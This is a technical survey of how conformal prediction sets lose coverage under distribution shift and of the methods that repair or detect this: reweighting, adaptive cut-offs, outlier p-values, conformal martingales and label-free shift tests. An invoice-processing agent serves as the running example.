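In several other studies, conformal sets lost coverage when the source of the data changed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. On test data from the same source as the calibration data, four of the five met a 90% coverage target. On patients from a second source, coverage was between 20.6% and 24.7%, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two possible answers at random.

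In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) separated two causes of such failures. They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and used 1,000 images for calibration. Coverage was on target for new images from the same clinics but fell short at two other clinics. It also fell short on images from the original clinics when they changed only the proportion that showed tumours.

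The second result is easy to overlook because no individual image looked unusual, but it follows from uneven coverage. Suppose 4% of invoices should be disputed, and the lists contain the right action for 60% of those and 91.25% of the others. Average coverage is then 90%. If disputes rise to 20% of invoices and nothing else changes, it falls to 85%. The researchers found similar unevenness in a second test, on seven skin conditions. Average coverage was on target, but the sets covered ordinary moles more often than promised and every other condition, including melanoma, less often.

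When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics, coverage returned to its target. A company that takes on a subsidiary with thousands of invoices could therefore recalibrate once reviewers have worked out the right action for enough of them, but recalibration can't help with the first invoice of a new kind.

With language models, a change of subject can be enough to break the guarantee. In the SConU experiments, Wang and colleagues calibrated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, with an allowed miss rate of 28%, and tested it on 13 other subjects. The miss rate usually exceeded the limit and reached 83% in mathematics. The answer sets averaged fewer than one answer per question in other subjects, so here too some of the misses came from empty sets, which would have been easy to catch.

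Wang and colleagues also report what they call coverage anomalies within a single subject, but the evidence is weak. For example, the model Qwen-2-7B had an average miss rate of 10.19% on health questions over 100 random splits, against a limit of 10%. The miss rate had a standard deviation of 2.85 percentage points between splits. Random splits of one collection are exchangeable by design, so chance easily explains an excess of 0.19 points.

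### Is the theorem at fault?

None of these results refutes the coverage theorem, which guarantees 90% coverage if the cases are exchangeable. In the studies with large losses, they were not. The kidney disease study describes the collapse in its own results as "not a failure of the conformal method itself".

Barber and colleagues tested the same idea by changing only the order of the data. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states using 3,444 observations over two and a half years. When they processed the observations in time order, a standard conformal method covered 85.2% of the true values, against a target of 90%. After they shuffled the observations, it covered 89.9%.

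The electricity result also supports a second defence, that mild shifts reduce coverage only slightly. Two and a half years of drift reduced average coverage by less than 5 points, although coverage was much lower during a long stretch in the middle. In Lee's comparison within 2018 and 2019, losses were 2 points or less. The loss was larger under a less gradual change. Barber and colleagues used counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed in the rest of the country between 2016 and 2020, and coverage was 74.3%.

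The second defence gives little protection in novel cases, though, because the distance used to judge whether a shift is mild is an average over all cases. If 20 new invoices in 10,000 are the only change, the total variation distance is 0.002 and overall coverage falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the lists can still be wrong for all 20.

Neither defence helps a company decide beforehand whether to trust its lists. Between February and July 2020, Lee's payment-terms models had 90.8% coverage on records held back for checking, and the plant models had 92.0%. After July, coverage fell by about 11 points for the plant models and by 77 points for the payment-terms models.

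## Restoring set coverage by reweighting or by learning from outcomes

Several methods can correct prediction sets when conditions change, but each requires information that the 999 calibration invoices do not contain. The company might know how the mix of invoices has changed, or only that it changes slowly. It might have thousands of new invoices but not know the correct action for any of them. Or it might find out after each decision whether the list included the correct action.

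### A known change in the mix of invoices

Suppose foreign invoices made up 20% of the total when the company collected its calibration data and now make up 60%, but the right action for any given invoice has not changed. This is a covariate shift. The calibration set contains 800 domestic invoices and only 199 foreign ones, so the foreign scores should get more weight.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how much more. They weight each calibration case by its likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is how common such an input is now divided by how common it was before. A foreign invoice gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a domestic one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For a new invoice $x$, the method converts the weights into shares of the total:

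$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The method then adds up the shares of the calibration scores, from the lowest score to the highest. The cut-off is the score at which the sum reaches 90%. The new invoice's own share is not added, because its correct action is unknown and the method therefore treats its score as infinite, the worst case.

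If the new invoice is foreign, the total weight is 199 × 3 + 800 × 0.5 + 3 = 1,000, and the cut-off is the score at which the calibration weights, summed from the lowest score up, reach 900. With equal weights, the cut-off would be the 900th smallest score, as in the ordinary method. If the ratios are correct, the lists contain the right action for at least 90% of invoices in the new mix.

An unusual invoice can have more than 10% of the total weight. The calibration invoices then have less than 90% between them, so no cut-off is high enough and the list includes all four actions, which amounts to the agent abstaining. If the calibration weights add up to 999, this happens when $w(x)$ is above 111, because 111/(999 + 111) is exactly 10%. Suppose requests to pay into a new bank account rise from 1 invoice in 10,000 to 300 in 10,000, and none of the calibration invoices contains one. Each new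 invoice with such a request has a weight of 300 and a share of about 24%, so the agent sends it to the reviewer.

Reweighting is the right response, but someone has to supply the ratio. For a kind of invoice that nobody has thought of, the company doesn't know how common it was or how common it will be. If such invoices could not occur before, computing the ratio means dividing by zero, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The duplicate bill after the supplier takeover also violates the other assumption. Its recorded fields used to mean "pay" and now mean "dispute", so reweighting can't help.

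The company can estimate the ratios if it has a large sample of new invoices, even if it doesn't know the correct action for each one. It trains a classifier to tell old invoices from new ones. If the classifier gives an invoice a probability $p$ of being new, the estimated ratio is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. The constant of proportionality cancels when the method computes shares.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to make some conditions more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted values on average, against a target of 90%. Weighting by the true likelihood ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%.

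Although these data had only five input variables, one of the two classifiers was certain that a measurement was new in about 2% of cases, which made the ratio infinite. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. If the company did the same after training on equal numbers of old and new invoices, no ratio could exceed 99. Triggering a list of all four actions takes a ratio of 111, so the limit could remove the method's protection against very unusual invoices.

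Weighting also makes coverage less predictable, because a few cases count for a lot. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the 999 invoices with weights of 3 and 0.5, this gives about 499.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same approach for label shift. If the share of invoices that should be disputed rises from 4% to 20%, each calibration invoice that should have been disputed gets a weight of 5 and each of the others gets 0.83. The new invoice's weight depends on which action the agent is considering, so the cut-off for "dispute" differs from the cut-off for the other actions.

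### Gradual drift

If conditions change slowly, the next invoice will resemble recent invoices more than old ones. Barber and colleagues therefore weight calibration invoices by recency, without measuring the change. The new invoice gets a weight of 1, the most recent calibration invoice 0.99, the one before it $0.99^2$, and so on. An invoice 69 places back counts about half as much as the new one.

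Because these weights do not depend on the data, they leave the coverage guarantee intact if nothing has changed. Incorrect likelihood ratios can reduce coverage even then.

Barber and colleagues applied their total variation bound to this scheme. If the distance between the distributions of two invoices grows by at most $\varepsilon$ for each place between them, coverage with a decay factor of $\rho$ falls by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the maximum loss is 2 percentage points.

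After a sudden change, the loss in coverage is at most $\rho^k$, where $k$ is the number of calibration cases collected since. The bound gives no protection for the first invoice after the change, when $k = 0$. With $\rho = 0.99$, coverage could be up to 37 points too low after 100 cases and up to 1 point too low after 459.

The company could choose a smaller $\rho$ to reduce the weight of old invoices faster. But the new invoice's share of the total weight is about $1-\rho$, so if $\rho$ is below 0.9, that share is above 10% and every list contains all four actions.

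On the Australian electricity data, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of values against a target of 90%. Recency weights raised coverage to 89.0% but made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers also gave recent data more weight in fitting the forecasting model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than the ordinary method's. Much of the benefit can therefore come from updating the model, and changing the cut-off alone can't replace that.

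Recency weights work only if the company soon learns the right actions for recent invoices. If that takes a month, even the newest calibration invoice is a month old. Most of the weight also goes to the kinds of invoice that have been common lately. If 20 invoices in 10,000 are of an unplanned kind, they will receive about 0.2% of the total weight on average, which is too little to move the cut-off much.

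### New invoices without correct actions

Some recent methods try to correct the lists using new cases whose answers are unknown. To make up for the missing answers, they assume something about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses the fact that a classifier scores every possible answer. The agent doesn't know which of the four actions is right for a new invoice, but the nonconformity score of the right one must lie between the lowest and the highest of the four. Over many new invoices, the lowest scores form one distribution and the highest form another, and the unknown distribution of correct scores lies between them. The method uses these two distributions to compute an upper limit on the coverage error, averaged over all possible coverage targets. It then weights the calibration cases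 to make this limit as small as possible.

A second version uses the score of an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities and the score of an answer picked at random. The distributions of these two scores don't always enclose the true one, but they usually did in the researchers' tests.

They tried both versions on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial damage such as noise and fog. There were 1,000 possible answers and the coverage target was 90%. These are the averages for the most severe damage:

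| Correction | Coverage | Answers per list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 3 |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 48.2% | 29 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 74.7% | 151 |
| Model's draw and random answer | 84.0% | 266 |
| Optimal weights | 89.7% | 339 |

The new method recovered most of the lost coverage, but a list of 266 answers is of little use to a reviewer. The list is that long mainly because of the damage to the images, since even the optimal weights needed 339 answers. When the damage was mild, coverage exceeded the target, reaching 92.7% with the first version of the method and 94.8% with the second. The lists averaged 18 and 29 answers, when about 11 would have been enough. Correia and Louizos warn that when little has changed, the correction can do worse than making no correction.

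Pseudo-calibration treats the model's best guess for each new case as the correct answer and computes the cut-off from those guesses. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, proved a bound on how far coverage can then fall below the target. They assumed that the mix of correct answers stays the same and that the inputs for each answer move only a limited distance. Under those assumptions, the shortfall is at most the classifier's loss on the old data plus a term that grows with the movement. With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.10 and a movement term of 0.05, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 65%.

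In the basic method, the model's best guess always has the lowest nonconformity score, so the cut-off is too strict. Apart from ties, a list never has more than one entry, and coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the guess with a random answer when the model is uncertain, and use old labelled data to decide how uncertain it has to be.

The tests used a coverage target of 80%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy noise, coverage was 30% with the old calibration data and 78% with the improved method. On handwritten digits with heavy noise, the improved method reached only 53%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 93% under mild noise, but with about 15 answers per list, compared with fewer than 6 when calibrated on the true labels. A company without labels could not tell which of these results it was getting.

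A third approach assumes that the new cases are a different mixture of familiar groups. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new case belongs to each group. They then choose the lowest cut-off $q$ for which

$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the estimated probability of group $k$, $n_k$ is the number of calibration cases in it and $m_k(q)$ is how many of those score $q$ or less. Suppose an invoice is equally likely to come from the domestic or the foreign group. A cut-off that includes 769 of the 800 domestic scores and 168 of the 199 foreign ones is high enough, because 769/801 is 96%, 168/200 is 84% and their average is 90%.

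The guarantee holds if the group probabilities are exactly right. Wang and colleagues also prove it under weaker conditions, where the probabilities only have to be right on average within each possible mixture. But the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known groups, so even an invoice from an entirely new group has its probability divided among them, just as the agent's model has to divide its confidence among four actions.

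None of the three methods would catch the duplicate bills. They look payable, so 300 of them would barely change the unlabelled data. Pseudo-calibration would even count them as evidence that the agent is doing well, because it would add each confident "pay" to the calibration data as a correct payment.

### Moving the cut-off after each outcome

If the company learns the right action after each decision, it can adjust the cut-off as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple way to do this. Their original version adjusts the error level used to compute the cut-off. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that moves the cut-off itself:

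$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

Here $q_t$ is the cut-off for invoice number $t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the list missed the right action and 0 if it didn't. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.05, each miss raises the cut-off by 0.045 and each correct list lowers it by 0.005, so one miss cancels nine correct lists.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these movements. After $T$ invoices,

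$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-\alpha) = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta}.$$

The left side is the difference between the actual and expected number of misses. The right side can't grow without limit, because the nonconformity scores lie between 0 and 1. If the cut-off rises above 1, the list contains every action, so it can't miss and the cut-off comes down. If the cut-off falls below 0, the list is empty, so it misses and the cut-off goes up. The cut-off can therefore never be more than 1.05 from its starting point, and dividing 1.05 by 0.05 gives a maximum difference of 21 misses. Over 10,000 invoices, the lists will miss between 979 and 1,021 times.

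This holds for any sequence of invoices, even one chosen by an opponent. But it requires that a list of all four actions is always right. Invoices like the one from the supplier with frozen assets break this condition, and enough of them could push the cut-off up indefinitely.

Gibbs and Candès tested the original version on daily forecasts of how much share prices would vary. They showed detailed results for four stocks on which a fixed error level had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage on these stocks varied no more than chance would explain. It also did well on the other eight stocks they examined.

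These forecasts suit the method because the true value arrives the next day and one bad interval does little harm. The invoice agent has a harder problem. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 when a new kind of invoice appears, and the model gives the right action a probability of only 0.05, which makes its nonconformity score 0.95. Seven misses in a row would raise the cut-off to 0.915 and an eighth to 0.96, so the lists will miss the right action at least eight times before they include it. Every correct list in between lowers the cut-off, so the number of misses will usually be higher.

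The cut-off may never get that high. Suppose 300 of the month's 10,000 invoices are duplicates and the lists miss all of them. The method can still reach 90% coverage overall without covering any duplicates, by making the lists for the other 9,700 invoices slightly longer until only 700 of them (7.2%) are missed.

A larger step size would speed up the response. At 0.4, a single miss would raise the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.96. But each correct list would then lower it by 0.04, so the lists would keep swinging between too long and too short even when nothing had changed. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast conditions are changing, which the company doesn't know. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2023), runs several step sizes in parallel and favours the ones that have worked best recently.

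The follow-up also discusses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the method might reach its target merely by compensating for past mistakes. In the extreme case, an agent would list all four actions nine times and then none the tenth time. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but its lists would contain no information. Gibbs and Candès present evidence that their newer method did not behave this way on stock prices and COVID-19 case counts. Good coverage can still require very long lists, as it did in Lee's sales-group task.

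### The cost of strict control when nothing has changed

Even a perfectly calibrated method doesn't miss exactly 10% of the time over every stretch of cases. If invoices are independent, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 30 over 10,000 invoices and 300 over a million. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 keeps the number of misses within 21 of its target in both cases, but it sometimes has to lengthen or shorten a good list to correct the count.

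Gui and colleagues worked out the drawbacks of requiring a method's miss rate after $T$ cases to always be within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of the target, whatever the data. The constant $\kappa$ is the gap allowed after the first case, and a larger $\beta$ makes the requirement stricter. The adaptive method with a fixed step size has $\beta = 1$.

They compare each method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and always has exactly 90% coverage. The cost is the number of cases in which the right answer is on one method's list but not on the other's. For stable data, they proved that the lowest cost any method can guarantee grows in proportion to

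$$T^{\max\{1/2,\;\beta\}}.$$

A requirement with $\beta$ up to 1/2 does not worsen the growth rate, because any method has to learn the right cut-off from data, and that alone produces a loss of order $\sqrt{T}$. When $\beta$ is above 1/2, the requirement allows less variation in the number of misses than would occur naturally, and the loss grows faster. Over a million cases, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{0.75}$ is about 32,000, though the actual losses also depend on constants.

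The method that achieves the best rate is ordinary split conformal prediction with two exceptions. If another miss would break the upper limit on misses, it lists every possible answer. If another correct list would break the lower limit, it returns an empty list to force a miss. For the invoice agent, both exceptions would send the invoice to the reviewer, which takes time but doesn't cause wrong payments.

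Adaptive conformal inference can also meet the weaker requirements if its steps shrink over time, but it does so less efficiently. Under mild conditions on the scores, its penalty grows as $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$. At $\beta = 1/2$, the penalty grows as $T^{0.75}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Simulations with 250,000 cases agreed with these rates. A company that wants long-run protection without changing its lists in quiet periods should therefore allow some variation in the count and intervene only when the count is close to the limit.

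### Feedback only on the cases the agent answers

Often the company learns only whether the action the agent took was right, and it gets no such feedback when the agent abstains. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method for this situation that controls selective risk instead of set coverage.

ExAUL keeps a list of possible confidence thresholds (1,000 in the experiments) and a probability for each. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to these probabilities and answers if the model's confidence is at least that high. It then lowers the probability of thresholds that lead to errors or unnecessary abstentions.

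One outcome provides information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8 and is wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same mistake. If it abstains at that confidence, every threshold above 0.8 would also have led to abstention. The method needs less feedback when it uses this information.

The guarantee limits excess errors, meaning those above the allowed share of answered cases. It holds even if an opponent chooses each question after seeing the earlier decisions. As a share of all $T$ cases, the limit shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, it is still about 13% after 10,000 invoices. Reducing it to 1% takes about 1.7 million invoices, or 14 years at the company's current volume.

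In practice the method can do much better than that. In one test, a language model generated questions about passages of text, GPT-5.4 answered them and another model judged the answers. After 15,000 questions, the error rate on those answered was about 11%, against a target of 10%. Without abstention it was about 19%.

Another test shows that an average error rate can hide differences between kinds of question. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from two collections, one harder than the other, into streams of 60,000 with a target error rate of 10%. In steady mixtures, GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0% with 20% hard questions and 13.8% with 80%. Across the mixtures, the error rate stayed at about 16–21% on the hard questions and 5–7% on the easy ones. The guarantee covers the whole stream, so it doesn't require the method to treat the hard questions more strictly.

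### Errors that nobody reports and payments that nobody can recover

Learning from outcomes works only if the company finds out what they were. A supplier will complain if the agent wrongly disputes a bill, but may keep the money and say nothing if the agent pays for the same delivery twice. A company that counts silence as success will record the list as correct and lower the cut-off by 0.005, when it should have raised it by 0.045. Each unreported duplicate therefore makes the agent slightly less cautious.

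Late discovery causes a similar problem. If the company finds duplicate payments only at the end of the month, the agent can pay all 300 before the first one affects the cut-off.

Even immediate feedback comes after the action. This is acceptable when the company can reverse a mistake or afford the loss. If each wrong payment loses $2,000, the eight misses needed to raise the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.95 cost $16,000. But if a forged invoice is for $5 million and the money can't be recovered by the next day, the first miss loses all of it before the cut-off can adjust. Adaptive conformal inference would still meet its guarantee, which limits how often the lists miss but not how much each miss costs. To stop that first payment, the agent would have to recognise from the invoice itself that something was new.

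## Testing whether a case or a stream of cases is new

A novelty test needs only the invoice, not the correct action for it, so the company can run the test before making any payment. The test scores how unusual the whole invoice is, for example by its distance from the most similar invoice in the training data.

### A p-value for one invoice

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any such score into a test. The company computes the score for its 999 calibration invoices and for the new one. The conformal p-value is

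$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one}}{n+1}.$$

If 24 of the 999 past invoices are at least as unusual as the new one, $p$ is 25/1,000, or 0.025. If none are, $p$ is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 past invoices.

The guarantee comes from the same counting argument as set coverage. A routine invoice is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. If the company stops every invoice at or below 0.01, it should expect about 100 false alarms a month. The 1% rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For the company's own set, the true rate will probably be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter p-value that limits the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set used, with a chosen level of confidence.

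The test does not limit the chance of missing a novel invoice. If the duplicate bills have the same mix of recorded fields as payable ones, their p-values have the same distribution, and the test stops 1% of them. A score that counted earlier payments against the same order number might catch most of them, but someone would first have to think of using that count.

A company can also learn the score from data. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) describes AdaDetect, which trains a classifier to distinguish one part of the old data from a pool of calibration and new cases. The classifier is trained without labels showing which cases in the pool are new, so the p-values remain valid.

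Testing many invoices at once takes more calibration data. Suppose the company wants at most 10% of the invoices it flags to be false alarms, on average. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags 20 invoices out of 10,000 only if their p-values are at most 10% of 20/10,000, or 0.0002. No p-value can be that small with 999 calibration cases, so the company would need at least 4,999.

Even with enough calibration data, detection can be poor. *Beyond Validity* (2026) reports tests of three detectors on eight datasets, with 5 anomalies in each batch of 100 cases and the same 10% target. With 2,000 calibration cases, the median detection rate across datasets was between 6.5% and 12.8%, depending on the detector. All three detectors caught more than 93% of the anomalies on one dataset, but none caught more than 2.6% on another.

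### Why no test catches every kind of novelty

A better score can't remove this problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm trained only on routine data can learn to detect every kind of novelty. The simplest obstacle is overlap. If novel and routine cases can look identical, as with the duplicate bills, no rule can separate them.

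In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that detection can be impossible even when routine and novel cases never overlap. Suppose none of the 999 past invoices is in Portuguese. Portuguese invoices may be routine but rare, or only forgers may send them. The past invoices would look the same either way, so the test must treat a Portuguese invoice the same way in both situations, and it will be wrong in one of them. A single rare kind of invoice hardly matters, but there may be endlessly many rare kinds that together make up a large share of all invoices, and no finite sample is enough to tell which of them are routine.

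Detection becomes possible with further assumptions. If every novel case is more than some known distance from all routine ones, the company can pass any invoice within that distance of a past invoice and stop the rest. This rule never misses a novel case, and its false alarms become rarer as past data accumulate. If routine invoices also vary only within a known range, the company can calculate in advance how many past invoices it needs to make false alarms rare. Other assumptions about how smoothly the data are distributed also make detection possible.

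Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard benchmarks partly because those benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. A forger who copies a real invoice is deliberately violating the distance assumption. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers should build different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

### Answers nobody has given before

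Some invoices need an action that isn't one of the agent's four, like the one from the supplier whose assets a court had frozen. The company can't predict what those actions will be, but it can estimate how often they will be needed.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, base their test on the Good–Turing estimator, a classical method for estimating the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unseen species. Suppose the company recorded the correct action for all 999 past invoices, and two of those actions appear only once in the records. The Good–Turing estimate is 2/999, so about 0.2% of new invoices, or 20 a month, should need an action that does not appear in the records.

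The p-value for "this invoice needs an unseen action" is slightly larger:

$$\frac{M_1+1}{n+1} = \frac{2+1}{1000} = 0.3\%,$$

where $M_1$ is the number of actions seen exactly once. If the new invoice did need an unseen action, the full pile of 1,000 would contain three invoices with one-off actions. Under exchangeability, each invoice in the pile is equally likely to be the latest, so the chance that the latest is one of those three is 3 in 1,000.

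Suppose the company wants 90% set coverage and has decided in advance to reserve 0.5 percentage points of its 10% miss allowance for unseen actions. It builds its lists with the remaining 9.5 points, which makes the cut-off the 905th smallest score. The p-value of 0.3% is within the reserve, so the lists need no extra entry. If the records contained ten one-off actions, the p-value would be 1.1%, and each list would need an extra entry meaning "something not seen before", which Xie and colleagues call a joker. For the invoice agent, adding a joker to every list would send every invoice to the reviewer.

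A refined version uses the invoice's features to add the joker less often. It counts only the one-off invoices that look at least as familiar as the new one. If three of the ten do, the p-value is 4/1,000 and the method can leave out the joker.

This extends the coverage guarantee to answers that nobody has listed, which ordinary conformal sets can't do. But it still assumes exchangeability. If a new sanctions law leads courts to freeze the assets of many more suppliers, unseen actions will be more common than estimated from the records. The prediction set for a familiar-looking invoice can also omit the joker even if the invoice needs an unseen action.

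### Betting against a stream

Several mildly odd invoices in a row can be strong evidence of a change even if none of them is alarming alone. Their p-values are hard to combine correctly because they all depend on the same 999 calibration cases. Bates and colleagues proved that a common method of combining p-values, when set to a 5% false alarm rate, has a rate of 20.5% if there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases. By their formula, the rate is about 31% for a month's 10,000 invoices.

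*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by comparing each invoice with all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the calibration data, and breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that small p-values will turn up too often. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by an amount that depends on the p-value. For the bet to be fair, this multiplier must average 1 over all possible p-values.

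One fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. It pays 5 times the stake at $p = 0.01$, returns the stake at 0.25 and loses half of it at 1. Suppose the gambler uses the 999 calibration invoices only for comparison and starts betting on the next one. A new kind of invoice appears three invoices later:

| Invoice | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.64 | 0.63 | $0.63 |
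| Routine | 0.25 | 1.00 | $0.63 |
| Routine | 0.81 | 0.56 | $0.35 |
| New kind | 0.01 | 5.00 | $1.74 |
| New kind | 0.04 | 2.50 | $4.34 |
| New kind | 0.01 | 5.00 | $21.70 |
| Routine | 0.49 | 0.71 | $15.50 |
| New kind | 0.01 | 5.00 | $77.50 |
| New kind | 0.04 | 2.50 | $193.76 |

The company sounds an alarm when the wealth reaches $100, which happens here at the fifth invoice of the new kind. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the test runs. The wealth is called a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. The gambler has to bet on p-values because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, a martingale that uses the full data can't grow under exchangeability and so has no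 power to detect a change.

The main weakness of this test is that the gambler loses money while nothing changes. With this bet, a routine invoice typically shrinks the wealth by about 18%. After 100 routine invoices, the wealth is around four billionths of a dollar, and the gambler would then need 15 invoices in a row at $p = 0.01$ to reach $100, compared with three at the start. After 1,000, the gambler would need 123.

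Older remedies measure how much the wealth has grown since some earlier point, but such a test will eventually give a false alarm, and its guarantee covers only the average time until it does. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, keep the original guarantee. Their gambler opens a new account at every invoice, with starting amounts that add up to no more than $1. An account opened just before a change has not lost money during the long routine period. If the starting amounts shrink in proportion to $k^{-1.1}$, where $k$ is the invoice's position in the stream, the account opened after 1,000 routine invoices starts with about $0.00005. It would reach $100 after about ten invoices at $p = 0.01$ instead of 123.

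In general, the delay of the single-account test can grow in proportion to the time before the change, while the new method's delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In one of the paper's simulations, the new method was up to about 350 times faster.

### Looking only for harmful changes

A stream test can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new letterhead. In Lee's study of supply-chain records, standard detectors raised alarms on every task, including those where the models' performance had not dropped. An alternative is to test for changes that would make the agent's decisions worse.

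If the company learns the correct actions, it can base the novelty score on the agent's errors. Vovk and colleagues did this with models that predicted wine quality, training them on white wines and then switching to red. The median delay before the alarm ranged from 51 to 721 wines, depending on the model and score. With a score based only on the distance to the nearest training wine, the alarm came after 27 to 29 wines. This score needed no quality ratings, but it would also have reacted to a change that left the predictions as good as before.

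Without correct actions, a test has to find indirect evidence of harm. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced such a test, called the Detectron. If the company had 50 recent invoices, it would train several alternative agents to match the original on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on those invoices. The training loss gives one training case more weight than all 50 invoices together, so the agents never give up agreement on the training data to disagree more on the invoices.

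If the training data clearly determine what to do with the new invoices, the alternatives can disagree on only a few of them. If they disagree on 30 of the 50, but on only 5 of 50 old invoices held back for comparison, the original agent's choices on the new ones are largely guesswork. The company repeats the comparison on many old batches to find the level of disagreement that only 5% of routine batches exceed.

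Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a successor, D3M, which needs neither the training data nor any retraining once the model is in use. It samples many variants of the network's last layer and measures how far they disagree with the average prediction. The table shows how often each method detected a change that had made a model less accurate:

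| Test data | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97% | 96% | 89% | 99% |
| New photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 | 37% | 83% | 40% | 74% |
| Heart-disease records | 24% | 82% | 38% | 69% |

The comparison slightly favours D3M, because it was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10% and the Detectron was allowed 5%. D3M's results on the heart data also varied widely between runs. It has the advantage of being designed to ignore harmless changes, and it gave few alarms on hospital records collected after 2018, where a model's accuracy had barely changed. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a better loss for training the Detectron's alternative models, but the new loss makes a difference only when there are three or more possible answers.

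The Detectron assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it would miss the duplicate bills. The training data firmly support paying invoices with those fields, so the alternative agents would all pay them.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the loss of accuracy depends on how many cases have moved to where the model makes mistakes, and no statistic computed without correct answers can measure that. The study tests a partial remedy: raising an alarm only if the data have changed and the model's confidence has also dropped. Across its datasets, the test correctly raised no alarm for 83% of harmless changes instead of 50%, while detection of harmful ones fell only from 80% to 77%. But a model can become more confident as it gets worse, as happened in the three worst supply-chain tasks.

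*WATCH* (2025) extends the betting test. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), the method adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm only when a shift is extreme or the correct answers change.

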